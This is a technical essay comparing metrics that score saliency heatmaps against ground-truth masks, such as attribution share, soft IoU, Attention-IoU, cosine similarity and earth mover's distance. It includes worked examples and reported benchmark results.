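If a user, such as a radiologist reading an X-ray, only needs a heatmap to point out one spot, checking the position of its peak may be enough. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) scores heatmaps this way on 520 findings. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside for 88.8%. These figures help users decide whether to trust the peak, but they don't measure how much attribution lies elsewhere.

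The task determines whether that omission matters. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* describes the ROC area as suitable for detecting objects but not for cropping or compressing pictures, which may depend on how much more important one region is than another. Checking whether a classifier relies on a watermark is closer to the second kind of task. So is judging how a heatmap will look to people, since the usual coloured overlay displays the values. For example, a secondary object at 0.8 of the maximum would look almost as hot as the primary one.

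Because average precision uses only the order of the attributions, it can also turn negligible differences into large ones. Suppose two of the grid's four mask pixels have an attribution of 0.5 and the other two have 0.0010, while every background pixel has 0.0011. Average precision is 0.625. If the background pixels drop to 0.0009, it rises to 1. The attribution share rises only from 98.7% to 98.9%, which better reflects how small the change is.

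Attribution methods still disagree when their values are dropped and only the ranks are compared. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Even when a score keeps the heatmap's values, the mask is still binary, so the score can't test how attribution is divided among the mask's pixels. A heatmap that puts all its attribution on one mask pixel has a share of 1, even if the model used all four equally. Testing those proportions would require graded ground truth. *Attention IoU* (2025) rejects ordinary IoU and the pointing game for a related reason. Both need a binary mask as an input, so neither can compare two graded maps.

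## Measuring the share of attribution inside the mask

The simplest score that keeps a heatmap's values is the attribution share. Write aᵢ for the attribution of pixel i and G for the mask:

share = Σ_{i∈G} aᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

On the sixteen-pixel grid, attribution adds up to 2.8 over the four mask pixels and 5.0 over all sixteen, so the share is 0.56. A pixel picked at random, with probability proportional to its attribution, would be in the mask 56% of the time.

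The share of attribution inside the mask has at least six names. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, computed it with bounding boxes and called it the energy-based pointing game. Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy; Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar call it attribution focus level; Zhou and colleagues call it Attr%; and Moayeri and colleagues call it saliency precision. *Respect the model* (2024) calls it attribution localization. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports one minus the share, as the false positive attribution rate.

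The versions differ mainly in how they handle negative attributions. Score-CAM, the heatmap method that came with the energy-based pointing game, keeps only positive values, so there are no negative ones to handle. Trędowicz and colleagues count only positive attribution. *TRACE* (2026), which applies the share to audio clips, allows positive, negative or absolute values.

Adding up signed values is a mistake because they can cancel. Suppose the mask holds +1.0, one part of the background holds +2.0 and another holds −2.0. The total is 1.0, so the signed share is a perfect 1. Counting only positive values gives 0.33, and using absolute values gives 0.20. If the background held only −0.5, the signed share would be 2.

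*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) also reports how much of the absolute attribution inside a box is positive. A low share would mean that the object's pixels in the heatmap mostly count against the class.

Min-max normalisation also distorts the share, though less obviously. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) applies it before computing the share. If the grid's top right pixel is −1, the share of positive attribution is still 0.56, but the share after min-max normalisation is 0.34, because normalisation raises every pixel by the same amount and most pixels are background.

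### One pixel or all of them

The plain pointing game uses only the highest pixel, so it can't detect attribution scattered elsewhere. *G-CAME* (2023) compares heatmaps for object detectors, programs that draw boxes around objects. With an older method, D-RISE, the highest pixel lay in the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of the attribution did. With the paper's new method, the figures were 98% and more than 65%. D-RISE's share is probably low mainly because the method averages many random masks, which leaves a positive value almost everywhere.

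Some evaluators give the pointing game a tolerance, so that coarse heatmaps can compete with fine ones. *Respect the model* expands the target by 15 pixels, which roughly quadruples the target area for a 30 × 30 pixel object. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a randomly placed peak would then hit the target about 7% of the time instead of 2%.

The pointing game is also noisier, since each image contributes only a hit or a miss. Trędowicz and colleagues tested three sizes of network on video and included random frame scores as a control. The control's peak fell inside the annotated step in 50%, 44% and 52% of clips, while the share of its attribution inside the step was 50% each time. Integrated Gradients also had a share of 50% on all three networks, so by this measure it did no better than chance.

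### Precision, averaged over thresholds

The share needs no threshold, but it is closely related to scores that do. A pixel with an attribution of 0.6 passes every threshold from 0 to 0.6, so its attribution equals the length of the range of thresholds it passes. Adding this up over the mask, and then over the whole image, gives

Σ_{i∈G} aᵢ = ∫ |A_τ ∩ G| dτ

Σᵢ aᵢ = ∫ |A_τ| dτ

where A_τ is again the set of pixels at or above τ. Pixel precision is |A_τ ∩ G| / |A_τ|, so

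share = ∫ precision(τ) · |A_τ| dτ / ∫ |A_τ| dτ

The share is therefore the average precision over all thresholds, weighted by the number of pixels kept. (This isn't the "average precision" of the precision-recall curve, which weights by gains in recall.) The derivation assumes that no attribution is negative. On the grid it looks like this:

| Threshold | Pixels kept | Of these, in the mask | Precision |
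|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 13 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 9 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | 50 | 28 | |

The totals give 28/50 = 0.56, as before. An unweighted average of the nine precisions would be 0.70. The weighted average is lower because low thresholds keep the most pixels and, on this map, are the least precise. The formula doesn't include recall, so it doesn't penalize a heatmap for missing most of the object.

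### Questions about rendered scenes

The most thorough test of heatmaps with this score is CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark that Arras and colleagues built. They wanted images in which only some of the objects matter, so their network answers questions about a picture. A different question about the same picture should produce a different heatmap.

The 10,000 images are computer renderings of three to ten simple solids on a grey surface. The solids come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and they often partly hide one another. There are 39,761 simple questions, such as what a particular sphere is made of. Each has one target object, which fills 2.6% of the image on average. Another 100,000 questions are complex and can involve comparing, counting or locating objects.

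Each question comes with a program, a series of steps that leads to the answer. For the question "Is anything else the same size as the shiny sphere?", the program selects the shiny objects, keeps the spheres among them, checks that exactly one is left, finds the other objects of that size, and reports whether there are any. Nobody knows for certain which of these objects a network needs, so Arras and colleagues made four masks for complex questions, each containing the one before it.

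| Mask | Objects included | In the example | Average part of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Those a step had to single out | The small shiny sphere | 5.1% |
| Unique first-non-empty | Also the last non-empty set before the answer | Adds three other small objects | 6.4% |
| Union | Also everything selected at any step | Adds a large shiny cylinder | 12.0% |
| All objects | Everything except the background | All objects | 16.2% |

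The network is a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image locations in light of the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues scored heatmaps only for correct answers, because a faithful heatmap should score poorly when the network relied on the wrong object. In one of their examples, the network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow ball, apparently because it had relied on a brown cylinder. All the heatmaps had a share of 0.0 on the ball.

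They compared ten methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output back through the layers in proportion to each neuron's contribution, and Excitation Backprop is a special case of it. Guided Backprop and Deconvnet discard negative signals on the way back. SmoothGrad and VarGrad take the mean and the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image. The table gives average scores on the simple questions.

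| Method | Share, target | Rank accuracy, target | Share, all objects | Rank accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
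| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

On the target object, the share and relevance rank accuracy (the top-K score from earlier) order the methods similarly. The orderings differ more on all objects, where SmoothGrad has more than twice Grad-CAM's share but a lower rank accuracy. SmoothGrad presumably puts a few very strong pixels on the objects and scatters weaker ones over the background. The strong pixels dominate the sum but fill only a few of the top K places. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, plain gradients and Grad-CAM both have a rank accuracy of 0.55, but their shares are 0.82 and 0.29.

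The two share columns show where the rest of the attribution went, which can't be determined from the target's share alone. Integrated Gradients puts about 26% on the wrong objects and 3% on the background, while Guided Backprop puts 14% on the wrong objects and 28% on the background.

On the complex questions, the choice of mask can greatly change the gap between two methods, though the order of the methods barely changes. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop score 0.67 and 0.65 on the unique objects, but 0.87 and 0.71 on the union.

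### What the pooling does to these numbers

All these shares depend on how the evaluator merges the three colour channels. In the discussion of binarisation, one pixel had channel values of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, and another had 0.3 in each channel. If only the first is in the mask, the share is 0.18 using the sum of the channels, 0.67 using the largest absolute value and 0.70 using the sum of squares.

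Arras and colleagues report only the score under the best of their ten pooling rules, so their tables don't show how much the choice of rule mattered on real heatmaps. Only Grad-CAM needed no pooling, because it has a single channel. The best rules for the share involved squaring, so the published 0.85 for LRP is a share of squared attribution. For plain gradients, the best version squared the gradient before the pooling squared it again, so the published 0.49 is a share of fourth powers. On the sixteen-pixel grid, squaring raised the share from 0.56 to 0.72, and fourth powers raise it to 0.87.

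This makes the comparison with Grad-CAM somewhat unfair. Its heatmaps here start as a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each about 18 pixels wide, and the average small target would fit inside one cell. If Grad-CAM lit only the correct cell, and a square target of that size sat at the cell's centre, smooth stretching would leave a share of about 0.37. Squaring the stretched map would raise that to 0.57. But Grad-CAM's actual average is 0.09, which is too low for either its resolution or the lack of squaring to explain fully.

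Other settings mattered at least as much. Integrated Gradients did best with the dataset's average colour as its reference image. With a black image, which its inventors used, both its share and its rank accuracy fell to 0.27. SmoothGrad's share would have been at least 0.10 lower under its inventors' recommended settings. Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the single-object masks, so the table shows what each method can do when tuned with ground-truth masks, which a user wouldn't normally have.

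They also checked the assumption that the network uses the target object to answer. A question about an object's colour can only be answered from the object itself, and scoring only colour questions changed the results of the three best methods by no more than 0.02. The target masks therefore seem about as good for the other simple questions as for these.

### Does the ranking hold elsewhere?

The ranking contradicts some earlier tests that randomised networks' weights. Guided Backprop failed those tests, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising the weights produces a network too different from the one being explained. Both findings could still be right, since a heatmap can highlight the correct object while depending little on some of the network's weights.

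Later results support LRP's ranking more than Guided Backprop's. In the letters-and-boxes experiments of Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, only a variant of LRP performed well throughout a complex rule, and Guided Backprop did badly even on simple ones. Zhou and colleagues got their best results from SHAP, which CLEVR-XAI didn't include. It seems reasonable to trust the top and bottom of the CLEVR-XAI table for networks like this one, but to be wary of applying its order to a large photograph classifier.

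### How the share can mislead

A heatmap with one bright pixel inside the mask and zeros everywhere else has a share of 1, even if the model used the whole object. A single extreme value can also dominate the score of an otherwise ordinary map. Raising the grid's weakest mask pixel from 0.4 to 4.5 increases the share from 0.56 to 0.76, while putting the 4.5 in the top right corner instead, outside the mask, lowers it to 0.29.

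*Restricting the Flow* (2020) rejects the share of attribution inside the mask as a metric because, on a ResNet-50, a few extreme pixels dominated the sum and made plain gradients look like the best method. It instead uses what amounts to relevance rank accuracy, with a bounding box as the mask.

Large masks raise every method's score. A uniform heatmap has a share of |G|/N, where N is the number of pixels in the image, so it would score 0.44 on an object box of average size in the VOC data. Wang and colleagues left out images in which the object filled more than half the picture for this reason. On 500 of the remaining ImageNet images, Score-CAM had a share of 63.7%, Grad-CAM 48.1% and plain gradients 41.3%. They don't give the score of a uniform map, so it's unclear how far any of these is above chance.

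Later papers found a much smaller lead for Score-CAM over Grad-CAM than the 15.6 points that Wang and colleagues reported. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* gives 51.1% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM on 1,000 images. *IS-CAM* (2020) gives 43.1% and 42.7% on 2,000 images with VGG-16, the type of network Wang and colleagues used. With ResNet-18, it puts Grad-CAM very slightly ahead. Differences in the choice of images, the normalisation or the code could explain the smaller lead, and I would not compare shares across papers without knowing these details.

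Faint background values are the other big problem, because there are so many background pixels. Let f be the fraction of the image the object covers, and let the background have b times the object's attribution per pixel. Then

share = f / (f + (1 − f)·b)

With b = 0.05, the background would look blank in most overlays, but the share is only 0.17 for an object covering 1% of the image and 0.51 for one covering 5%, compared with 0.94 for one covering 44%.

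Whether this is a fault depends on the heatmap. If the attributions add up to the model's score, as with Integrated Gradients, the faint, diffuse attribution is part of that score and should count. If the method's zero point is arbitrary, as with an average of random masks, it may mean nothing.

### Correcting for size

The usual correction is lift, the share divided by |G|/N. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' heatmap has a median share of 78.3% on VOC and 4.8% on brain scans, but the lifts are 1.71 and 2.31, so the brain-scan heatmaps are more concentrated inside the mask relative to chance.

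But lift also has a size bias, because it can't exceed N/|G|. That limit is about 2.25 for an object that covers 44% of the image and 100 for one that covers 1%. The table shows the same method on VOC objects of different sizes. The third column is an approximation, calculated as lift times average area.

| Average area of the object | Median lift | Approximate share | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|
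| 2.5% | 6.22 | 15% | 40 |
| 7.4% | 4.95 | 37% | 14 |
| 15.2% | 3.45 | 52% | 6.6 |
| 27.2% | 2.44 | 66% | 3.7 |
| 63.9% | 1.34 | 86% | 1.6 |

The method does best on small objects when scored by lift, but on large ones when scored by share. Dividing the lift by its maximum doesn't help, since that gives the share again. The safest comparison is between methods on the same images, or on objects of similar size.

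Lift also assumes that an uninformative heatmap is uniform, but real ones have structure. Suppose a map highlights the central half of every image evenly, without using the model. An object that covers 25% of the image and lies within that half gets a share of 0.5 and a lift of 2. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) therefore measures chance, instead of calculating it, by scoring random maps with the same support through the same procedure. For thresholded heatmaps of heart ultrasounds, chance was 0.164 in adults and 0.124 in children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid. Without this step, the gap might have looked like a difference between the models.

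Another way to correct for size is to compare average attribution per pixel inside and outside the mask. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) divides the outside average by the inside average, so a high value suggests that the classifier relies on context. On the grid, the outside average is 0.18 and the inside average is 0.70, so the ratio is 0.26.

Moayeri and colleagues use a similar score, Δ Densities, which they describe as a difference, but their printed formula is a ratio of inside to outside. For the grid, the difference is 0.52 and the ratio is 3.8. They report averages near zero for one group of networks, which makes more sense for a difference, since a ratio near zero would mean almost no attribution on the objects. They found the score useful for sorting images, and the lowest-scoring ones included photographs in which the heatmap highlighted water around a ship or branches around a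 bird.

### Recall, and what else drew the attribution

Because the share doesn't measure recall, Moayeri and colleagues pair it with saliency recall, the fraction of the mask covered by the strongest pixels that together hold 75% of all attribution. The single bright pixel gets a share of 1 but a saliency recall of 0.25 on the grid's four-pixel mask. A uniform map has a recall of about 0.75 on any mask, so a high recall means little unless the share is high too. The two scores can also rank classes differently. Birds and ships did well on recall but not on the share, and Moayeri and colleagues' explanation is that recall tends to be higher for small masks.

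They also tested reliance on the object without heatmaps, by adding noise either to the object or to the background and measuring the network's accuracy. Call the two accuracies a_obj and a_bg, and their mean ā. Relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_obj) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest accuracy gap possible for that mean accuracy, so the score runs from −1 to 1. A network that is 80% accurate with a noisy background and 60% accurate with a noisy object scores 0.2/0.6 = 0.33.

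Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image designed to fool them) had the lowest sensitivity to the object of any group, yet their Grad-CAM heatmaps aligned well with the objects. Noise is an imperfect test of what a network uses on clean images, but this result is still a reason to doubt that a high share of attribution inside the mask means the network relies mainly on the object.

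When the share inside the mask is low, it helps to measure where the rest of the attribution went. The letters-and-boxes experiments reported a separate share for irrelevant objects, and *TRACE* does the same for sound. It reports separate shares for the target sound, named distractors and everything else, subtracting any overlap so that the shares add up to 1. It also divides each region's share by the fraction of the clip's length that the region covers, as lift does with area.

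The region with the largest share of the attribution can differ from the region where attribution is densest. Suppose that in a ten-second clip the target lasts four seconds and gets 50% of the attribution, while a barking dog lasts one second and gets 30%. The target has the larger share, but its attribution density is 1.25 times the clip's average, compared with 3 times the average for the dog.

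## Measuring overlap on unthresholded values

The attribution share penalises attribution outside the mask but not gaps inside it, so a heatmap with a single bright pixel inside the mask can score 1. Several other scores use the heatmap's values and penalise both, but they compare a graded heatmap with a mask of ones and zeros, so they favour heatmaps that are flat inside the mask.

### Soft IoU

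Soft IoU replaces the pixel counts in ordinary IoU with sums. Write aᵢ for the attribution of pixel i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gᵢ for its value in the mask. Then

soft IoU = Σ min(aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, gᵢ)

At each pixel inside the mask, the minimum of the heatmap and mask values is the attribution, and the maximum is 1. At each pixel outside it, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is the attribution. Soft IoU is therefore the total attribution inside the mask, divided by the sum of the mask's area and the total attribution outside it. For a binary heatmap, this equals the ordinary IoU.

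On the sixteen-pixel grid, dividing by the maximum of 0.9 gives totals of 3.11 inside the mask and 2.44 outside, so soft IoU is 3.11/(4 + 2.44) = 0.48. The share inside the mask is higher, at 0.56, because its denominator is 3.11 + 2.44 instead of 4 + 2.44. Without max normalisation, soft IoU is 0.45. With it, changing the top right pixel to an outlier of 4.5 lowers soft IoU to 0.11, so soft IoU is no more robust to outliers than AUC-IoU.

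*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a soft version of F1. Soft precision is the share of attribution inside the mask, calculated on absolute values, and soft recall is the attribution inside the mask divided by the mask's area. On the grid these are 0.56 and 0.78, which gives an F1 of 0.65. The formula that converts IoU to Dice still holds, and the soft IoU of 0.48 gives the same result (2 × 0.48/1.48 = 0.65). Soft F1 and soft IoU therefore rank heatmaps of the same image identically.

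In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) used soft IoU to test the Explainer, a second network they trained to produce a mask for each class a classifier recognises. They merged the masks for all the classes in each image and compared the result with object outlines, on 210 images from Pascal VOC and 1,000 from COCO, another set of everyday photographs. They also scored maps with the same value at every pixel. The table gives soft IoU in percent.

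| Map | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTIS | 39.9 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| Explainer | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 27.4 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 35.0 | 34.9 | 29.2 | 29.8 |
| **1 at every pixel** | 33.7 | 33.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.8 | 30.8 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| RISE | 28.6 | 28.4 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| iGOS++ | 24.1 | 24.3 | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| **0.5 at every pixel** | 23.4 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

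A map of ones, which contains no information, scores better than Grad-CAM, RISE and iGOS++ in every column, and better than the Explainer in the last column.

The reason is that a map of ones gets full credit for coverage, and its penalty for stray attribution is limited when the objects are large. Let the objects fill a fraction f of the image, and let the heatmap average p inside them and q outside. The heatmap beats the map of ones only if

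p > f + (1 − f)·q

If the objects fill a third of the image and the heatmap averages 0.1 outside them, it must average more than 0.4 inside them to win. A heatmap that averages 0.35 inside loses, even though its attribution is 3.5 times as dense on the objects as off them.

Stalder and colleagues note that IoU can favour very large masks. Mean absolute error, which they also report, can favour very small ones. On COCO, a map of zeros has a lower error than any of the explanation methods. Reporting both scores helps, but including constant maps, such as the map of zeros, is more useful because it shows how much of a score requires no ability to locate the object.

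### How soft IoU differs from the area under the IoU curve

Soft IoU and AUC-IoU both avoid choosing a threshold, and they are closely related. The following derivation isn't taken from either paper.

As in the derivation for the share, a pixel's attribution is the length of the range of thresholds it passes. Likewise, the minimum of aᵢ and gᵢ is the length of the range in which both pass, and the maximum is the length of the range in which at least one does. A mask pixel has the value 1 and passes every threshold, so summing over the image gives

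Σ min(aᵢ, gᵢ) = ∫ |A_τ ∩ G| dτ

Σ max(aᵢ, gᵢ) = ∫ |A_τ ∪ G| dτ

with τ running from 0 to 1. Therefore

soft IoU = ∫ |A_τ ∩ G| dτ / ∫ |A_τ ∪ G| dτ

AUC-IoU = ∫ ( |A_τ ∩ G| / |A_τ ∪ G| ) dτ

AUC-IoU averages the IoUs at all thresholds with equal weight. Soft IoU weights each one by the size of its union, because it integrates the intersections and unions before dividing. On the grid, the intersections for the nine bands between successive values add up to 28 and the unions add up to 58, so soft IoU is 28/58, or 0.48. AUC-IoU is the plain average of the nine IoUs, which is 0.51.

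AUC-IoU and soft IoU can be much further apart when the background is large and faint. Suppose an object fills 5% of the image with attributions of 1, and the background has 0.1 everywhere. For thresholds up to 0.1, the whole image passes and the IoU is 0.05. Above that, the IoU is 1. AUC-IoU is about 0.9, because the background lowers the IoU at only a tenth of the thresholds. Soft IoU is 0.34, because the background's total attribution is almost twice the object's. As with the share, counting the faint background is fair only if the heatmap's zero point is meaningful.

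### Attention-IoU

Soft IoU needs heatmaps on a scale from 0 to 1. *Attention IoU* instead divides each map by its own sum, so that both maps add up to 1, like probabilities. With x and y for the two rescaled maps, the score is

Attention-IoU = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ ((xᵢ + yᵢ)/2)²

The score is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Because of the rescaling, it doesn't depend on the units of attribution or the size of the target, provided both maps grow or shrink together. This suited the paper, which studied biases in classifiers of face photographs, where one attribute may concern the hair and another only the eyes.

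The grid's Attention-IoU of 0.87 isn't comparable to its soft IoU of 0.48, because Attention-IoU doesn't reduce to ordinary IoU even when both maps are binary. If two binary maps are the same size and share a fraction r of their pixels, ordinary IoU is r/(2 − r) and Attention-IoU is 2r/(1 + r). The grid's top four pixels, three of which are in the mask, have an ordinary IoU of 0.60 and an Attention-IoU of 0.86.

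The paper validated the score on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The share of training images in which the background matched the bird's type varied from 50% to 100%. The background carries no information about the bird's type at 50%, while at 100% a network can classify the image from the background alone. Twenty networks trained at each level then classified the same balanced test images.

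As the match between bird and background rose from 50% to 100%, the average Attention-IoU between the Grad-CAM heatmap and the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21. This is good evidence that the score falls when a network stops using the object. The score fell by 42% and accuracy by 74%, although the paper describes the fall in the score as almost exactly mirroring the proportional fall in accuracy.

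One likely reason for the smaller fall is that even a uniform heatmap, which gives no information about where the object is, gets a high score. It scores 4f/(3f + 1), where f is the fraction of the image the object covers. For a bird that covers 15% of the image this is 0.41, so a heatmap that scores 0.42 might contain almost no information about the bird's position.

Attention-IoU can also compare two heatmaps without a mask. In the face photographs, the labels for blond hair and wavy hair correlate about equally with the label "male". But the heatmap for blond hair overlaps more with the "male" heatmap than the one for wavy hair does, which suggests that the network uses some of the same regions for blond hair and "male". The overlap measures only location, a limitation noted in the paper. A network could use a region's colour for one label and its shape for the other.

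Eye-movement research has an older score, SIM, which also scales both maps to sum to 1 and then adds up the pixelwise minima. For a binary mask of K pixels, SIM equals the attribution share, except that each pixel can contribute at most 1/K. The grid scores 0.56 on both, but a heatmap with all its attribution on one mask pixel has a SIM of 0.25 and a share of 1.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats the heatmap and the mask as two long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them:

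cosine = Σ aᵢgᵢ / ( √Σ aᵢ² · √Σ gᵢ² )

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the scale of the heatmap, so the heatmap needs no normalisation. The grid scores 2.8/(1.71 × 2) = 0.82. A uniform map scores √f, where f is the fraction of the image the mask covers, so it scores 0.5 when the mask covers a quarter of the image.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity to judge other metrics. Many metrics don't use a mask, and it is hard to know which of these to trust. The paper creates images with masks, scores heatmaps against the masks by cosine similarity, and checks which mask-free metrics agree with those scores.

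The images show circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on backgrounds from the crowded *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes use the same backgrounds, so the background doesn't indicate the class. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy, and ten explanation methods produced the heatmaps.

ROAD, one of the metrics tested, removes pixels in order of attribution, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and compares the effects on the model's confidence. It uses only the pixels' ranking. To demonstrate this, Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ heatmap to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and makes the map look almost uniformly hot. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while their own metric, ARCC, fell from 0.83 to 0.63 because it combines ROAD with two scores that depend on the values. The same transformation lowers the grid's cosine similarity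 from 0.82 to 0.61.

ARCC agreed best with cosine similarity on the shapes. Average Drop, a widely used measure of how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the highlighted regions, agreed least. When the researchers repeated the comparison on *FunnyBirds*, a benchmark of rendered birds from Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

These results support the criticism of Average Drop more strongly than they support ARCC over ROAD. Cosine similarity responds to attribution values, so a metric that also responds to them has an advantage. That advantage disappeared when the reference was the FunnyBirds score, which relies largely on how a bird's parts rank by attribution. Which metric scores better may depend mostly on whether the reference uses values.

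The mask may also include pixels that the networks didn't use. High accuracy on these images shows that the networks used the shapes, but not that they used every pixel of them. Zhang and colleagues ask how anyone could know whether a network recognises a square by its whole area, its sides or just its corners. In their own test, a network with perfect accuracy used the objects at the edge of the image and ignored one in the centre that was also meant to matter.

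### Earth mover's distance

The scores so far don't measure how far misplaced attribution is from the object. A heatmap that misses the object by a few pixels and one that highlights the opposite corner both score zero. Earth mover's distance accounts for how far the attribution would have to move to match the mask.

It treats the heatmap as piles of earth and the mask as holes to fill, with the two rescaled to the same total. The cost of moving some earth is the amount times the distance, and the earth mover's distance is the lowest total cost of filling every hole. *XAI-TRIS* turns this into a score:

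score = 1 − (lowest total cost) / (longest distance between two pixels)

Suppose an object is a 20 × 20 pixel square in a 100 × 100 image, and the heatmap highlights a square of the same size next to it, 20 pixels to the right. All the attribution has to move 20 pixels and the image diagonal is 140 pixels, so the score is 1 − 20/140 = 0.86. If the heatmap is 60 pixels off, the score is 0.57. Soft IoU, cosine similarity and the share are 0 in both cases.

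The example also shows that the scale is compressed. A heatmap that misses the object completely can still score well over 0.5, so a score of 0.86 is hard to judge without knowing what a uniform or random map would get. *XAI-TRIS* scores such controls on its block-shape images, including edge detectors, which outline whatever is in the picture without using the network. When the background was smoothed noise, one of them, the Laplace filter, beat nearly all of the sixteen explanation methods on two of the four problems. Smooth backgrounds have few edges, so most of the filter's response was presumably at the shape.

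Earth mover's distance penalises omissions fairly lightly, because attribution on one part of the object has to move only a short distance to cover the rest. *XAI-TRIS* illustrates this with made-up heatmaps, where one that marks only a subset of the shape scores better than one that traces the outline. The paper acknowledges that the score still somewhat penalises a heatmap for leaving out pixels the model didn't use, so it also reports the attribution share. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reports both scores too, but reverses them so that lower is better. A higher value in a table column headed "EMD" can therefore mean a better or worse result, depending on the paper.

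Other papers pair earth mover's distance with different scores. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) uses the pixelwise minimum. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. This penalizes heatmaps harshly, because the divergence from a binary mask is infinite if any mask pixel has zero attribution, unless the evaluator adds a small constant. The paper's version of earth mover's distance also penalizes a difference in total attribution, but that penalty is zero in the paper because both maps are probability distributions.

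Comparing centres accounts for distance with less computation. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Hardware-Software Design for Low-Data Spatial Defect Detection*, found IoU inadequate for heatmaps of scratches and spots on transparent plates. They average three scores, which measure the distance between the centres of the heatmap and the defect, the share of strong attribution inside the defect, and coverage. But attribution split evenly on either side of a defect has the same centre as the defect without overlapping it. Each of the three scores also needs a threshold.

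### A mask has no strengths

Since a binary mask doesn't specify how strong attribution should be at each pixel, the overlap scores treat every mask pixel as equally important. For example, the earth mover's score in *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform, reaches 1 only when the heatmap "perfectly and evenly covers" the ground truth.

The table gives five heatmaps for the grid's four-pixel mask.

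| Heatmap | Soft IoU | Attention-IoU | Cosine | Earth mover's score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 on all four mask pixels, 0 elsewhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on the mask pixels, 0 elsewhere | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| The original grid | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 on one mask pixel, 0 elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
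| 1.0 everywhere | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Suppose the model relies on the four pixels in the proportions 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The second heatmap is then exactly right and the first is wrong, but the first scores higher on all four overlap measures. The gap is largest for soft IoU, at 0.30, and only 0.02 for Attention-IoU.

The last two rows show a worse problem. If the model uses a single pixel, the fourth heatmap is perfect. The fifth contains no information, yet it gets the same overlap scores. They tie exactly only because one pixel is a quarter of the mask and the mask is a quarter of the grid. With a larger mask, the uninformative map would beat the fourth on soft IoU, as it beats Grad-CAM in the results of Stalder and colleagues.

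A faithful heatmap can also score lower than one with obvious errors. If the model relies on one mask pixel ten times as much as on each of the others, the correct heatmap has a soft IoU of 0.33. A heatmap that highlights the whole mask and seven background pixels at full strength has a soft IoU of 0.36. The correct heatmap scores higher on both cosine similarity (0.64 to 0.60) and Attention-IoU (0.74 to 0.70).

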